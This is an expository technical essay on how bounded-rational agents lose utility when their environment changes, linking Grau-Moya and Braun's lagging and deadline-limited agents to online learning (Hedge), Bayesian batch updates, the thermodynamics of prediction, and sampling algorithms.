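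This is easy to see when the change reverses. The utilities move by −2 and 5, then move back by 2 and −5 in the next step. At $\beta = 5$ the agent gains 1.5 from the first move, switches to $b$, and then loses 5 when $b$ falls. It ends 3.5 down even though the utilities are back where they started. At $\beta = 0.1$ the agent switches only partly and ends 1.18 down, so higher precision leads to a larger loss in this case.

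A second set of simulations varied both $\beta$ and $N$. The free energy difference doesn't depend on $N$, and the net utility rises towards it as the change becomes more gradual. In the example at $\beta = 1$, the dissipated utility is 2.81 for one step, 1.16 for two, 0.50 for four and 0.23 for eight. It goes to zero as $N$ goes to infinity.

Grau-Moya and Braun also state, without a proof, that $N+1$ steps never waste more than $N$ steps. This holds whenever two actions start out equally likely, as they do in the simulations. It fails, for example, with the same $\beta = 5$ and changes of −2 and 5 if $b$ has a prior probability of one in a million.

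With two steps the agent wastes 0.82, and with three it wastes 1.66. The first of two large steps gives the agent enough evidence to switch to $b$, but the first of three smaller steps leaves it with a 10% chance of choosing $b$, so it also misses most of the second step. Halving every step never increases the loss, because the agent's expected gain per unit of change only rises as it adapts. Slower change generally wastes less, but not for every pair of step counts.

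### The same rule in online learning

The update in the $N$-step model has a long history outside the theory of bounded rationality. In online learning, a branch of machine learning, a learner repeatedly spreads its weight over a fixed set of $K$ options. van Erven, Koolen and colleagues (2011), in *Adaptive Hedge*, describe the order of play: the learner first assigns a probability to every option, and only then does each option incur its loss. The lagging agent is in the same position. The standard strategy, *Hedge* or the *exponential-weights rule*, multiplies each weight by an exponential factor after every round:

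$$w_{t+1,k} \propto w_{t,k}\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_{t,k}}$$

Here $\ell_{t,k}$ is the loss of option $k$ in round $t$, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Setting $\eta = \beta$ and the loss equal to $-\Delta U(x)/N$ gives the agent's update exactly.

The other quantities also match. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, 2013) analyses Hedge using a *mix loss*, $-\frac{1}{\eta}\ln\sum_k w_{t,k}e^{-\eta\ell_{t,k}}$, which is the free energy difference of one step with its sign reversed. The paper's *mixability gap*, the learner's real loss minus the mix loss, equals the dissipated utility of that step.

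Their analysis measures *regret*, the learner's total loss minus that of the option that turned out best. Regret has two parts, and in the agent's terms they are

$$\max_x\Delta U(x) - \mathcal{U}^N_{\text{net}} = \bigl[\max_x\Delta U(x) - \Delta F\bigr] + \mathcal{U}^N_{\text{diss}}$$

The term in brackets is the utility lost to limited precision, and the last term is the utility lost to lag. In the four-step example at $\beta = 1$, the agent falls 1.19 short of the best action, with 0.69 lost to limited precision and 0.50 to lag. At $\beta = 5$ it falls 0.875 short, with 0.14 lost to limited precision and 0.74 to lag. Higher precision reduces the first loss and increases the second. Dissipated utility alone is therefore a poor guide to which of two agents does better, because it compares each agent only with one that has the same precision and no lag.

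Whether high precision helps depends on the sequence of changes, as simulations by de Rooij and colleagues show. They ran 1,000 rounds with two options whose losses alternated between 0 and 1. The first option started with a loss of one half, so the option with the better record was always about to do worse. A learner that put all its weight on the current leader, which corresponds to infinite precision, ended with a regret of about 500. Hedge also did badly with $\eta = 1$, but $\eta \approx 0.07$ kept its regret low. They then changed the opening so that the lead never switched after the first round, and following the leader ended with a regret of only 0.5.

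### How fast the loss shrinks

Grau-Moya and Braun show that the loss vanishes for infinitely slow changes, but they don't say how quickly. The link to online learning gives a rate. The derivation below applies a standard inequality to their model and is not from their work.

*Hoeffding's lemma* concerns a random quantity $X$ that always lies in an interval of length $r$. For any number $\lambda$,

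$$\log E\bigl[e^{\lambda X}\bigr] \le \lambda E[X] + \frac{\lambda^2 r^2}{8}$$

Let $R$ be the range of $\Delta U$, the difference between its highest and lowest values. In one step the agent draws an action from $p_{t-1}$, and the change in that action's utility is $X = \Delta U(x)/N$, which lies in an interval of length $R/N$. The dissipated utility of the step is the free energy difference minus the average gain, and the lemma with $\lambda = \beta$ gives

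$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log E_{p_{t-1}}\bigl[e^{\beta X}\bigr] - E_{p_{t-1}}[X] \;\le\; \frac{1}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\beta^2 (R/N)^2}{8} = \frac{\beta R^2}{8N^2}$$

Adding up $N$ steps gives

$$\mathcal{U}^N_{\text{diss}} \le \frac{\beta R^2}{8N}$$

van Erven and colleagues use the same lemma to prove that the mixability gap lies between 0 and $\eta/8$ when losses lie between 0 and 1. The bound above is their result with a different range, summed over the steps. Twice as many steps halve it, and twice the range quadruples it.

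In the example, $R = 7$, so the bound for four steps is $1.53\,\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$ this is 0.153, close to the actual loss of 0.148. At $\beta = 1$ it is 1.53, three times the actual loss. At $\beta = 5$ it is 7.66, which is too large to be useful because the loss from even a sudden change is less than half of that.

For precise agents there is a better bound, and it needs no lemma. The free energy difference of a step equals the expected gain under the new policy minus a cost of computation, so it can't exceed that expected gain. The loss in step $t$ is then at most $E_{p_t}[X] - E_{p_{t-1}}[X]$. When these differences are added up, all the intermediate terms cancel:

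$$\mathcal{U}^N_{\text{diss}} \le \frac{E_{p_N}[\Delta U] - E_{p_0}[\Delta U]}{N}$$

In the example, the right-hand side is at most $(5 - 1.5)/N$ at any precision. For four steps this is 0.875, the loss of the infinitely precise agent in the table. Together, the two bounds imply that the loss falls at least as fast as $1/N$ and that higher precision stops increasing it beyond a certain point. Both bounds rely on the change coming in equal steps in a constant direction.

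### A Bayesian learner that takes its data in batches

Bayesian inference fits the same scheme. A learner has a belief $p_0(\theta)$ about an unknown quantity $\theta$ and observes data $D$. If the "utility" of each hypothesis is the log-likelihood $\log p(D\,|\,\theta)$, the equilibrium policy is

$$p(\theta\,|\,D) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(\theta)\,p(D\,|\,\theta)^\beta$$

At $\beta = 1$ this is Bayes' rule. As $\beta$ goes to infinity, the learner puts all its belief on the hypothesis that fits the data best and ignores its prior.

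The lag comes from the order of events, since the learner meets each batch of data with the belief it formed from the earlier batches. Grau-Moya and colleagues measure how badly that belief fits by the expected *surprise*:

$$S = -\sum_{n=1}^{N}\int p(\theta\,|\,X_1,\dots,X_{n-1})\,\log p(X_n\,|\,\theta)\,d\theta$$

The surprise $S$ corresponds to negative net utility, so the dissipated utility is $\Delta F + S$. The free energy difference $\Delta F$ is the logarithm of the probability of the whole dataset under the prior, so it doesn't depend on how the data are split into batches.

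A learner estimated the mean of a normal distribution from 100 data points drawn with mean 5 and variance 4. It received the data in equal batches of 100, 50, 25, 20, 10, 5, 2 or 1 points, so it made between 1 and 100 updates. Surprise and dissipation were highest when the learner took all the data at once, and they fell as the batches got smaller. The free energy difference was the same for every batch size.

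The size of the effect depends on the prior. For example, with a normal prior of mean 0 and variance 1, the formula for the relative entropy between two normal distributions gives an expected dissipation, averaged over possible datasets, of about 312 for a single batch, 26 for ten batches of ten, and 3.4 for points taken one at a time. The first of the ten batches accounts for about 23 of the 26. As with the precise agent in the two-action example, most of the loss comes before the first update.

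The environment does not change in this example. The true mean stays at 5, and only the learner's evidence grows. The example also assumes that a hundred updates use no more resources than one. The dissipation depends on how the learner makes predictions. The formula for $S$ describes a learner that picks one value of $\theta$ at random from its belief and predicts with that. If it averaged the predictions of all values of $\theta$ instead, its total surprise would be $-\Delta F$ for any batch size, by the chain rule of probability, and there would be no dissipation. Small batches reduce dissipation because they soon narrow the belief, so the prediction from a randomly picked $\theta$ is close to the average prediction.

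### Why adapt after the action?

Grau-Moya and colleagues raise an objection to their own model. A physical system responds to its surroundings at every instant, so how one divides time into steps doesn't matter. A decision-maker in this model, however, acts and receives its utility at one distinct moment, so adapting afterwards can help only with later decisions. If the utilities change arbitrarily, it doesn't help with those either.

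For example, when the change comes and goes, an agent that never updates gains 1.5, loses 1.5 and breaks even, while the agent with $\beta = 1$ adapts perfectly after the first move and ends 3.49 down. When the change continues in one direction over four steps, the agent that adapts does better, gaining 3.81 compared with 1.5 for the one that never updates.

Their answer is the condition that the changes in each step are small and accumulate. They compare it with common assumptions in theories of learning, such as that all data points come independently from the same distribution, or that utilities can move only within a limited interval at each step. The formula for dissipated utility doesn't need this condition, and neither do the Jarzynski and Crooks relations, two equalities from physics that they carry over to this model. All three hold for arbitrary changes, including those where the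 agent would do better not to adapt.

Of the two parts of the condition, accumulation seems to do more of the work. For small changes, one update alters the agent's expected gain in the next step by approximately

$$\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{p_{t-1}}\!\left(\Delta U_t,\,\Delta U_{t+1}\right)$$

where the covariance runs over the actions, weighted by the current policy. It is positive if the actions that have just improved tend to improve again. Small changes that keep reversing make it negative, and then adapting does harm however small they are.

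The condition also depends on what the sum counts. Because the sum contains only the increments in utility, an update after the last change adds nothing to it, even if the agent keeps choosing $b$ for years. If the agent collected the full value of its action every time it acted, a single large, lasting change would be enough to make adapting worthwhile. Grau-Moya and colleagues instead let the agent compute after the change but before it acts, so that adapting improves the current action directly.

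## A system driven by a partly predictable signal

The lagging agent never anticipates a change, so its loss doesn't show how much of the change it could have foreseen. *The thermodynamics of prediction* (Still, Sivak and colleagues, 2012) studies a related problem in physics. A random signal from the surroundings keeps disturbing a system, such as a molecule in a cell, which wastes energy as it responds. The paper divides this waste into the energy wasted while the signal changes and the energy wasted while the system catches up. The first part is proportional to the information in the system's state that the change has made useless.

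### Memory and predictive power

Let $x_t$ be the signal and $s_t$ the state of the system at time $t$. Each time step has two halves:

1. The signal moves from $x_t$ to $x_{t+1}$ while the state stays at $s_t$. The system's energy $E(s,x)$ changes, and this change is work.
2. The signal stays at $x_{t+1}$ while the state *relaxes* from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$, exchanging heat with its surroundings.

The lagging agent follows the same order of events, and work done on the system corresponds to utility that the agent loses.

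The state depends on earlier values of the signal and therefore carries information about it. The usual measure is *mutual information*, $I[s;x] = H[s] - H[s\,|\,x]$. Here $H[s]$ is the entropy of the state, or the uncertainty about it, and $H[s\,|\,x]$ is the uncertainty that remains once the signal is known. Still and colleagues define two quantities:

$$I_{\text{mem}}(t) = I[s_t;x_t], \qquad I_{\text{pred}}(t) = I[s_t;x_{t+1}]$$

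The *memory* $I_{\text{mem}}$ is the information the state contains about the present signal, and the *predictive power* $I_{\text{pred}}$ is the information it contains about the next one. The *nonpredictive information*, or "nostalgia", is $I_{\text{mem}} - I_{\text{pred}}$.

A system can have predictive power without forecasting anything. For example, a thermometer reading can be used to estimate the temperature a minute from now, because temperatures change slowly.

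### Why useless memory wastes energy

Free energy keeps its form out of equilibrium. Averaged over signals, it is

$$F[s\,|\,x] = \langle E(s,x)\rangle - \frac{1}{\beta}H[s\,|\,x]$$

Some of the work done on the system is stored as free energy and could be recovered in principle. The dissipated work is the rest. While the signal changes, it equals

$$\begin{aligned}
W_{\text{diss}} &= \langle E(s_t,x_{t+1})\rangle - \langle E(s_t,x_t)\rangle - \bigl(F[s_t\,|\,x_{t+1}] - F[s_t\,|\,x_t]\bigr) \\
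&= \tfrac{1}{\beta}\bigl(H[s_t\,|\,x_{t+1}] - H[s_t\,|\,x_t]\bigr) \\
&= \tfrac{1}{\beta}\bigl(I_{\text{mem}}(t) - I_{\text{pred}}(t)\bigr)
\end{aligned}$$

The energies cancel in the second line. The third line uses the definition of mutual information, in which $H[s_t]$ appears twice and also cancels.

Because the energies drop out, the result holds for any energy function and at any distance from equilibrium. The signal can follow any random process, and the system needn't encode the statistics of that process. But Still and colleagues assume that the system has no influence on the signal.

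Relaxation cannot increase the system's free energy on average, so it can only add to the dissipation. The total dissipation is therefore at least the nonpredictive information summed over all steps and divided by $\beta$. Still and colleagues use this bound to tighten *Landauer's principle*, which sets the minimum heat a device must release when it erases information. Their version adds the nonpredictive information to that minimum, so a device with a memory can approach Landauer's limit only if its memory is as predictive as possible.

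### A signal with two values

Suppose the signal is either 0 or 1 and flips with probability 0.1 at each step. The state is also 0 or 1. It relaxes fully in every step and then matches the current signal with probability 0.95, so a mismatch must have $\frac{1}{\beta}\log 19 \approx 2.94/\beta$ more energy than a match.

With natural logarithms, the memory is

$$I_{\text{mem}} = \log 2 + 0.95\log 0.95 + 0.05\log 0.05 \approx 0.495$$

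The state matches the next signal with probability $0.95\times 0.9 + 0.05\times 0.1 = 0.86$, so

$$I_{\text{pred}} = \log 2 + 0.86\log 0.86 + 0.14\log 0.14 \approx 0.288$$

The system therefore dissipates about $0.206/\beta$ while the signal changes. Mismatches become 9 percentage points more common, which raises the average energy by $0.09\times 2.94/\beta \approx 0.265/\beta$. This increase is the work done on the system, which dissipates the remaining $0.059/\beta$ when its state relaxes.

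The formula for the lagging agent gives the same total. An agent with precision $\beta$, for whom the matching action is worth $2.94/\beta$ more than the other, dissipates $\frac{1}{\beta}\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p_1) \approx 2.65/\beta$ whenever the signal flips and nothing otherwise. With one flip in ten steps, the average is $0.265/\beta$ per step.

The memory is 0.495 at every flip probability, but the other quantities vary (dissipation in units of $1/\beta$ per step):

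| Flip probability | Predictive power | Dissipated at the change | Dissipated in relaxation | Total | Share at the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.469 | 0.0257 | 0.0008 | 0.0265 | 97% |
| 0.1 | 0.288 | 0.206 | 0.059 | 0.265 | 78% |
| 0.3 | 0.066 | 0.428 | 0.367 | 0.795 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.495 | 0.830 | 1.325 | 37% |
| 1 | 0.495 | 0 | 2.650 | 2.650 | 0% |

As the flip probability goes to 0, the loss at the change shrinks in proportion to it and the loss in relaxation shrinks in proportion to its square, so almost all of the remaining loss occurs at the change. At a flip probability of 0.5, the next signal is equally likely to take either value. The state's information about the present signal is then useless for predicting the next one, and the loss at the change reaches its maximum of $0.495/\beta$.

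In the last row, the signal flips at every step, so its next value is perfectly predictable. The system's state therefore carries as much information about the next value as about the present one, and the system dissipates nothing when the signal changes. But it still relaxes towards the present value, so it mismatches the next one 95% of the time, and its total dissipation is ten times that at a flip probability of 0.1. Reversing its response would cut the mismatches after each change to 5%.

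The nonpredictive information therefore leaves out any loss from having a good prediction but not using it. At a flip probability of 0.1, the system has little to gain from using the prediction, because the best guess is that the next signal will be the same as the present one.

### From the physical system to the decision-maker

If the utilities change at random and the agent catches up fully after each action, the system's total dissipation equals the agent's dissipated utility averaged over the possible sequences of changes.

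The split doesn't carry over so easily, because mutual information requires a random signal and Grau-Moya and colleagues use a fixed sequence of utilities. The formula can still be applied to a fixed sequence, but with no uncertainty about the signal, memory and predictive power are both zero, so all the dissipation occurs during relaxation. In the earlier example with utility changes of −2 and 5, the whole loss of 2.81 at $\beta = 1$ is therefore relaxation loss.

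The split therefore depends on what one treats as known, and the two parts are not fixed contributions from change and from lack of foresight. In the binary example, someone who sees only the new signal cannot recover the $0.206/\beta$. Someone who also remembered the previous signal would know whether it had just flipped, and could in principle recover that energy with suitable equipment.

Grau-Moya and colleagues also contrast the fixed dynamics of the physical system with an agent that adapts. This difference is small for the lagging agent, since "adapt fully after every action" is itself a fixed rule, and the binary system follows it. The difference matters more for an agent that deliberates. Still and colleagues don't treat equilibrium as a goal, whereas Grau-Moya and colleagues, who regard the two analyses as complementary, are interested in how an agent approaches equilibrium and the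 resources it uses on the way.

Unlike a physical system, an agent also has a reason to track the signal, so low dissipation alone is a poor target for it. A state that ignores the signal has no memory and dissipates nothing. In the binary example, if the energy gap were smaller, so that the state matched the present signal only 75% of the time, total dissipation would fall from $0.265/\beta$ to $0.055/\beta$, but the state would match the next signal 70% of the time instead of 86%. Still and colleagues accordingly claim only that a system that keeps a memory must be predictive to be as efficient as possible.

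### How close the bound comes

Quenneville and Sivak (2018), in *Energy Dissipation and Information Flow in Coupled Markovian Systems*, calculated what share of the dissipation falls at the change. They began with a two-state system and a two-state signal, as in the example above, but used very short time steps, so that the system usually has no time to relax fully. If $\kappa$ is the rate at which the signal switches and $k$ the rate at which the system settles, the share is at least

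$$\frac{1}{1+\kappa/k}$$

The share equals this value when the signal barely affects the system's energy. Stronger signals raised the share in every case they computed, but this has not been proved in general. When the signal is slow compared with the system, the share approaches 100%, and the bound of Still and colleagues becomes exact. In the binary example with a flip probability of 0.1, a version of the formula for longer time steps gives a lower bound of 49%, while the actual share is 78%.

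Marzen and Crutchfield (2017), in *Prediction and Power in Molecular Sensors*, noted that nobody had guaranteed that the bound is tight for more complicated signals. They modelled an ion channel, a pore in a cell membrane that opens when certain molecules bind to it, and used a signal whose next change depended on how long it had stayed at its current value. Inefficient prediction accounted for a large part of the channel's power consumption. But better prediction didn't mean lower energy use overall, since channels that needed more molecules to bind at once had both higher predictive power and higher power consumption.

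Marzen and Crutchfield also measured prediction differently, by how much information the system's state carries about the signal's whole future, including when it will next change. As time steps get shorter, the next signal becomes almost identical to the present one, so predictive power about the next signal alone becomes almost identical to memory.

### Waste or learning?

*Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines* (2019) points out that in a steady state the nonpredictive information equals the *learning rate*, the information about the signal that the system gains through its own dynamics. They are equal because memory stays constant on average, so relaxation must restore whatever information the signal's change made obsolete. In the binary example, both are 0.206 per step. A system can't track this signal without continually losing and regaining information,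 so high nonpredictive information may only mean that the system is keeping up with a signal that changes a lot.

*Universal thermokinetic decomposition of short-time information fluctuations* (2026) finds that over short times dissipation doesn't generate information, but it can make the amount a system acquires vary less from one run to the next. An analysis of averages, like that of Still and colleagues, wouldn't show this benefit.

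In *On the Thermodynamics of Prediction under Dissipative Adaptation*, Ueltzhöffer (2020) argues that a structure faces strong pressure to avoid useless memory when the energy it can harvest barely exceeds what it needs to maintain itself. He expects this for structures that live off the energy left by other structures, as life on Earth lives off sunlight. The argument is theoretical. He lists conditions under which a simulation should produce predictive structures, but he didn't run one.

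*Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) accepts that useless memory wastes energy, but argues that thermodynamics alone doesn't determine which of the things a system learns are relevant to it. In the binary example, a state that tracked an irrelevant signal with the same statistics would have the same memory and predictive power. For a decision-maker, the utility function determines what is relevant.

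### When the system influences the signal

Everything so far assumes that the system does not influence the signal. *Energy and information flows in autonomous systems* (2022) derives a continuous-time version of the bound and shows where this assumption enters. If the system does influence the signal, the information term can change sign, and the usual measure of the system's dissipation can become negative. The same apparent violation of the second law of thermodynamics occurs in Maxwell's demon, a thought experiment in which a being uses information about molecules to extract work from heat.

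Fiderer, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Information Thermodynamics of Agents*, prove that influence on the signal can reverse the case for prediction. Their agent acts, receives an observation, updates its memory and acts again, extracting work from its environment along the way. The most it can extract per round, in units of the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, is the long-run average of

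$$H(A_t\,|\,M_t) - H(S_t\,|\,M_t)$$

where $A_t$ is the action, $S_t$ the observation that follows it and $M_t$ the memory, with entropies in bits. The agent gains from actions that its memory doesn't reveal and loses from observations that its memory doesn't predict.

If actions don't affect observations, the agent can pursue both aims at once by randomising its actions, forgetting them, and using its memory for prediction. Fiderer and colleagues prove that efficient agents must then be as predictive as their memory size allows, which agrees with Still and colleagues.

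The two aims conflict if actions do affect observations. In the paper's simplest example, action 0 always leads to observation 0, while action 1 leads to 0 or 1 with equal probability. To predict as well as possible, the agent must remember which action it took, but then the first term is zero and the agent can't extract net work. The agent that extracts the most work has no memory. It chooses action 0 about 71% of the time and extracts up to 0.272 units per round.

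In a second example, Fiderer and colleagues varied how strongly actions affect observations. The most predictive agents were efficient when the influence was absent or total. At intermediate strengths, numerical optimisation found better agents, which remembered some of their past actions and forgot the rest.

These agents' only goal is to extract work, and Fiderer and colleagues leave agents with other goals to future research. Their theorem doesn't imply that a decision-maker would gain utility by predicting less. But under the theorem, the claim that efficient systems must be predictive applies only to signals the system can't influence. The model of Grau-Moya and colleagues also meets this condition.

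## An agent that must act before its computation ends

The lagging agent acts before it has computed anything for the new utilities. A chess player with a minute on the clock is better off because she sees the new position before she moves and can think about it until her time runs out. Grau-Moya and colleagues use this example to introduce their second model, in which the agent observes the change, deliberates for a limited time and then acts on the policy it has reached. The utilities stay fixed after the change, so any loss comes from the deadline.

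### Net utility when deliberation has a cost

Let $\tilde p$ be the policy the agent has reached at the deadline. Its net utility $\overline{U}_{\text{net}}$ is the usual objective at $\tilde p$, the expected utility gain minus the cost of computation. Since any policy falls short of $\Delta F$ by its relative entropy from $p_1$, converted into utility, the dissipated utility is

$$\overline{U}_{\text{diss}} = \Delta F - \overline{U}_{\text{net}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p\,\|\,p_1)$$

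If the agent has no time to compute, $\tilde p = p_0$ and its loss equals the lagging agent's, while with unlimited time $\tilde p = p_1$ and the loss is zero.

For a series of changes, Grau-Moya and colleagues add up the net utility of each choice. At time $t_n$ the agent moves from action $x_{n-1}$ to $x_n$, which contributes

$$U(x_n,t_n) - U(x_n,t_{n-1}) - \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p(x_n\,|\,x_{n-1},t_n)}{p(x_n\,|\,x_{n-1},t_{n-1})}$$

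The lagging agent was credited with the change in the value of its old action, $x_{n-1}$, whereas the deliberating agent is credited with the change in the value of its new action, minus a penalty for making that action more likely than it was under the previous policy. The sum still counts only changes in utility, not payoff accumulated over time.

### When the draws run out

An agent with a deadline needs an *anytime* process, one that can give an answer whenever it is interrupted. Rejection sampling doesn't quite qualify, because it has no answer until it accepts an action. Grau-Moya and colleagues therefore have the agent take a fresh action from its prior policy $p_0$ if it accepts none of its $k$ draws.

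Each draw fails with probability $1 - 1/\bar n$, where $\bar n = e^{\beta T}/Z$ is the expected number of draws in an unlimited search. All $k$ fail with probability

$$q_k = \left(1-\frac{1}{\bar n}\right)^k = \left(1 - Z e^{-\beta T}\right)^k$$

Since an accepted action follows $p_1$ however long it took to find, the policy at the deadline is a mixture:

$$\tilde p_k(x) = (1-q_k)\,p_1(x) + q_k\,p_0(x)$$

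In the example with two actions whose utilities change by −2 and 5, the lagging agent with $\beta = 1$ loses 2.81. One draw before acting reduces the loss to 1.19, two reduce it to 0.50, and five reduce it to 0.03. Because relative entropy is convex, the loss is at most $q_k$ times the lagging agent's loss, so it shrinks at least geometrically with the number of draws.

Grau Moya's thesis contains a slightly different procedure, which returns the last draw if the agent rejects every draw. An agent that reaches draw $k$ takes it whether or not it passes the test, so the test matters only for the first $k-1$ draws, and the resulting policy is $\tilde p_{k-1}$. This difference hardly matters with 200 draws, but it matters a lot with one, because the agent then acts on its prior.

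### Precision under a deadline

Take the 1,000 equally likely actions again, with one worth 5 and the rest worth 0, and stop the search after 200 draws.

| $\beta$ | Finishes in time | Takes the best action | $\Delta F$ | Net utility | Dissipated utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 1.2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 79% | 10.2% | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.004 |
| 1.5 | 27% | 17.3% | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
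| 2 | 19% | 18.1% | 1.57 | 0.52 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 18% | 18.2% | 2.70 | 0.65 | 2.05 |

The agent with $\beta = 1$ misses the deadline in about a fifth of trials but loses only 2.5% of its free energy difference. Its equilibrium policy already takes a worthless action 87% of the time, so falling back on the prior changes little. The agent with $\beta = 2$ loses two thirds of its free energy difference because it is compared with a higher standard, but it still takes the best action more often than the agent with $\beta = 1$.

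High precision can still do harm under a deadline. It does none here because every action is either the best or worthless. Suppose instead that one action is worth 5, 99 are worth 4 and 900 are worth 0, and that the agent has only 20 draws. Before any deduction for computation, an agent with $\beta = 1$ averages 2.2, while one with $\beta = 10$ averages 0.49. The more precise agent rejects nearly every action worth 4, then runs out of time and picks at random.

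Much of that loss comes from the fallback rule. An agent that remembered the best action it had drawn, like the one with the urn in Ortega and Braun's example, would average 3.5 with the same 20 draws. The mixture formula describes a searcher that discards every action it rejects, and I expect few practical planners do that.

### Choosing among eight lights

Grau-Moya and colleagues simulated this model with a variation of Hick's task, a standard experiment on reaction times. Eight light bulbs start dark and then all light up at different intensities. The agent has limited time to pick the brightest, which has the highest utility. Precision here represents how well the agent tells the intensities apart.

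The agent faced two patterns of light intensities in turn. It began each choice with the same uniform prior, so it carried nothing over from one choice to the next. It searched by rejection sampling, with the aspiration level set to the brightest light. The simulations covered precisions up to about 14 and limits of one to five draws.

Net utility rose with the number of draws. The free energy difference rose with precision but didn't depend on the number of draws. The loss was largest for a precise agent with few draws, at roughly half a unit over the two choices. A precise agent that accepted only the brightest of eight lights would need eight draws on average and would finish within five draws in only 49% of trials.

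Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest measuring the same loss in people by giving them the same choices once with a time limit and once without. The average dissipated utility is the relative entropy between the two sets of choice frequencies, divided by $\beta$. They would also estimate $\beta$ from the choices made without a limit. In practice, the estimate of dissipated utility becomes infinite if hurried people sometimes pick a light that unhurried people never pick. The proposal also assumes that the unhurried choices are at equilibrium.

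### Following a gradient

The second simulation concerns actions on a continuous scale, such as how far to move a hand. The agent holds a provisional action $x$ and keeps adjusting it:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \alpha\,\frac{\partial U}{\partial x} + \alpha\,\xi(t)$$

The agent moves in the direction of increasing utility, faster where the slope is steeper, while random noise $\xi$ perturbs its path. Physicists call this *Langevin dynamics*, and it closely resembles stochastic gradient descent, the method used to train most neural networks. At the deadline the agent stops and takes whatever action it has reached.

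For a quadratic utility $U(x) = -(ax^2+bx)$ and a normal prior with mean $\mu_0$ and variance $\sigma_0^2$, the policy stays normal throughout. Writing $m = -b/2a$ for the best action, $\sigma_\infty^2$ for the variance at equilibrium and $c = 2\alpha a$, its mean and variance are

$$\mu(t) = m + e^{-ct}(\mu_0 - m), \qquad \sigma^2(t) = \sigma_\infty^2 + e^{-2ct}(\sigma_0^2-\sigma_\infty^2)$$

So the average action closes a fixed fraction of the remaining distance in each unit of time, and the spread settles at twice that rate. The agent approaches a sharper peak (a larger $a$) more quickly.

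The simulated agent started with mean 0 and variance 1 and met two utility changes in succession. Unlike in the task with lights, the policy it reached in the first trial became its prior in the second. The paper prints both utility formulas without the overall minus sign that its general form requires. With the sign restored, they are

$$\Delta U_1(x) = 1 - 0.2(x-1)^2, \qquad \Delta U_2(x) = 1 - 0.4(x-2.25)^2$$

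Grau-Moya and colleagues varied the precision up to about 14 and the number of steps up to about 40. Net utility ranged from roughly −0.9 to 1.2, and the loss ranged from close to zero to about 2.4.

An agent that takes no steps shows how the negative values arise. Whatever its precision, it would average $1 - 0.2(1+1) = 0.6$ on the first change and $1 - 0.4(2.25^2+1) \approx -1.43$ on the second, or −0.83 in total. Since the free energy difference rises with precision, the precise agent again can lose the most by stopping early. An agent that has barely moved is also badly placed for the second change here, whereas the agent with the lights starts afresh each time.

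### A change in the middle of the deliberation

In all these simulations, the utilities stay fixed while the agent computes. Grau-Moya and colleagues don't examine what happens if the utilities change again before the deadline, so the following analysis applies their algorithms to a case outside their model.

Suppose the change comes after $m$ of the $k$ draws, and the agent looks up the current utility at every draw. A rejection sampler's rejected proposals can't mislead it, but an accepted one can. If the agent acts as soon as it accepts something, it has already acted when the change arrives. But if it must answer at a fixed moment, it holds an accepted action until then, and the action may go stale. With primes for the new environment, the policy at the deadline is

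$$\tilde p = (1-q_m)\,p_1 + q_m(1-q'_{k-m})\,p'_1 + q_m\,q'_{k-m}\,p_0$$

An agent that notices the change can remove the first term, which is the stale part, by discarding its current action and starting again. It then has the same policy as an agent that had only $k-m$ draws.

A Metropolis-Hastings chain carries its current action over, and how long that action matters follows from a result by Wang (2020), in *Exact Convergence Analysis of the Independent Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms*. He studies chains whose challengers don't depend on the current action, as in the version that Grau-Moya and colleagues use. Let $w^*$ be the largest ratio $p_1(x)/p_0(x)$ over all actions. One can split each step of the chain into two possibilities: with probability $1/w^*$ it lands on an exact draw from $p_1$, and otherwise it moves in some other way. After $n$ steps the distance from equilibrium is therefore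 at most

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{w^*}\right)^n$$

wherever the chain started. Wang proves that the worst case really does shrink at this rate.

When the aspiration level is the best action's utility, $w^*$ equals $\bar n$, so this bound equals $q_n$, the probability that a rejection sampler has found nothing after $n$ draws. In the example with 1,000 actions, a chain that starts from the prior has exactly the mixture policy after 200 steps.

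Now let the value of 5 move to a different action after 100 of the 200 draws, with the old best action dropping to 0. The chance of taking the new best action at the deadline is:

| | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| No change during the search | 10.2% | 18.1% |
| Rejection sampler that keeps an accepted action | 3.3% | 8.6% |
| Rejection sampler that starts again | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Metropolis-Hastings chain | 7.0% | 9.6% |

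An agent that read the utilities only at the start would take the new best action in about one trial in a thousand. Among agents that continue to read them, keeping an accepted action hurts the less precise rejection sampler more, because it has already accepted one in 54% of trials when the utilities change, compared with 10% at $\beta = 2$.

The chain does as well as the sampler that starts again, even without an instruction to discard anything. The action it held before the change is now no better than any challenger, so it is replaced at the next step. More generally, when challengers are drawn from the prior, carrying over a bad action delays the chain by at most one step compared with starting again. Even if the change leaves the chain at the worst action, the first challenger replaces it, which puts the chain where a fresh draw from the prior would have put it. If the chain is at a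 better action, its prospects are at least as good.

If the old best action is still good after the change, continuing the chain can be better than restarting it from the prior. For example, if that action's utility drops only from 5 to 4 while another's rises to 5, the chain with $\beta = 2$ ends with an average utility of 1.12 before computation costs, compared with 0.82 if it had restarted at the change.

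The gradient-following agent has no such protection because it can't jump. Suppose it starts at 0 and gets halfway to the best action at 1, and the best action then moves to −1. The agent must now travel 1.5, while one that hadn't started would have to travel only 1. If the best action moves to 2 instead, the early start shortens the remaining distance from 2 to 1.5. Whether early deliberation helps this agent depends on the direction of the next change, much as it did for the lagging agent.

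### Lower precision or an interrupted search?

So far, a deadline has cut the search short without changing $\beta$. Grau Moya represents a lack of time differently, by assuming that the agent processes information at a fixed rate $r$. With a deadline of $\Delta t$, the agent can process at most $M = r\,\Delta t$, so it looks for the policy with the highest expected utility among those with $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0) \le M$. The solution has the same exponential form as $p_1$, but $\beta$ is now set so that $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0) = M$.

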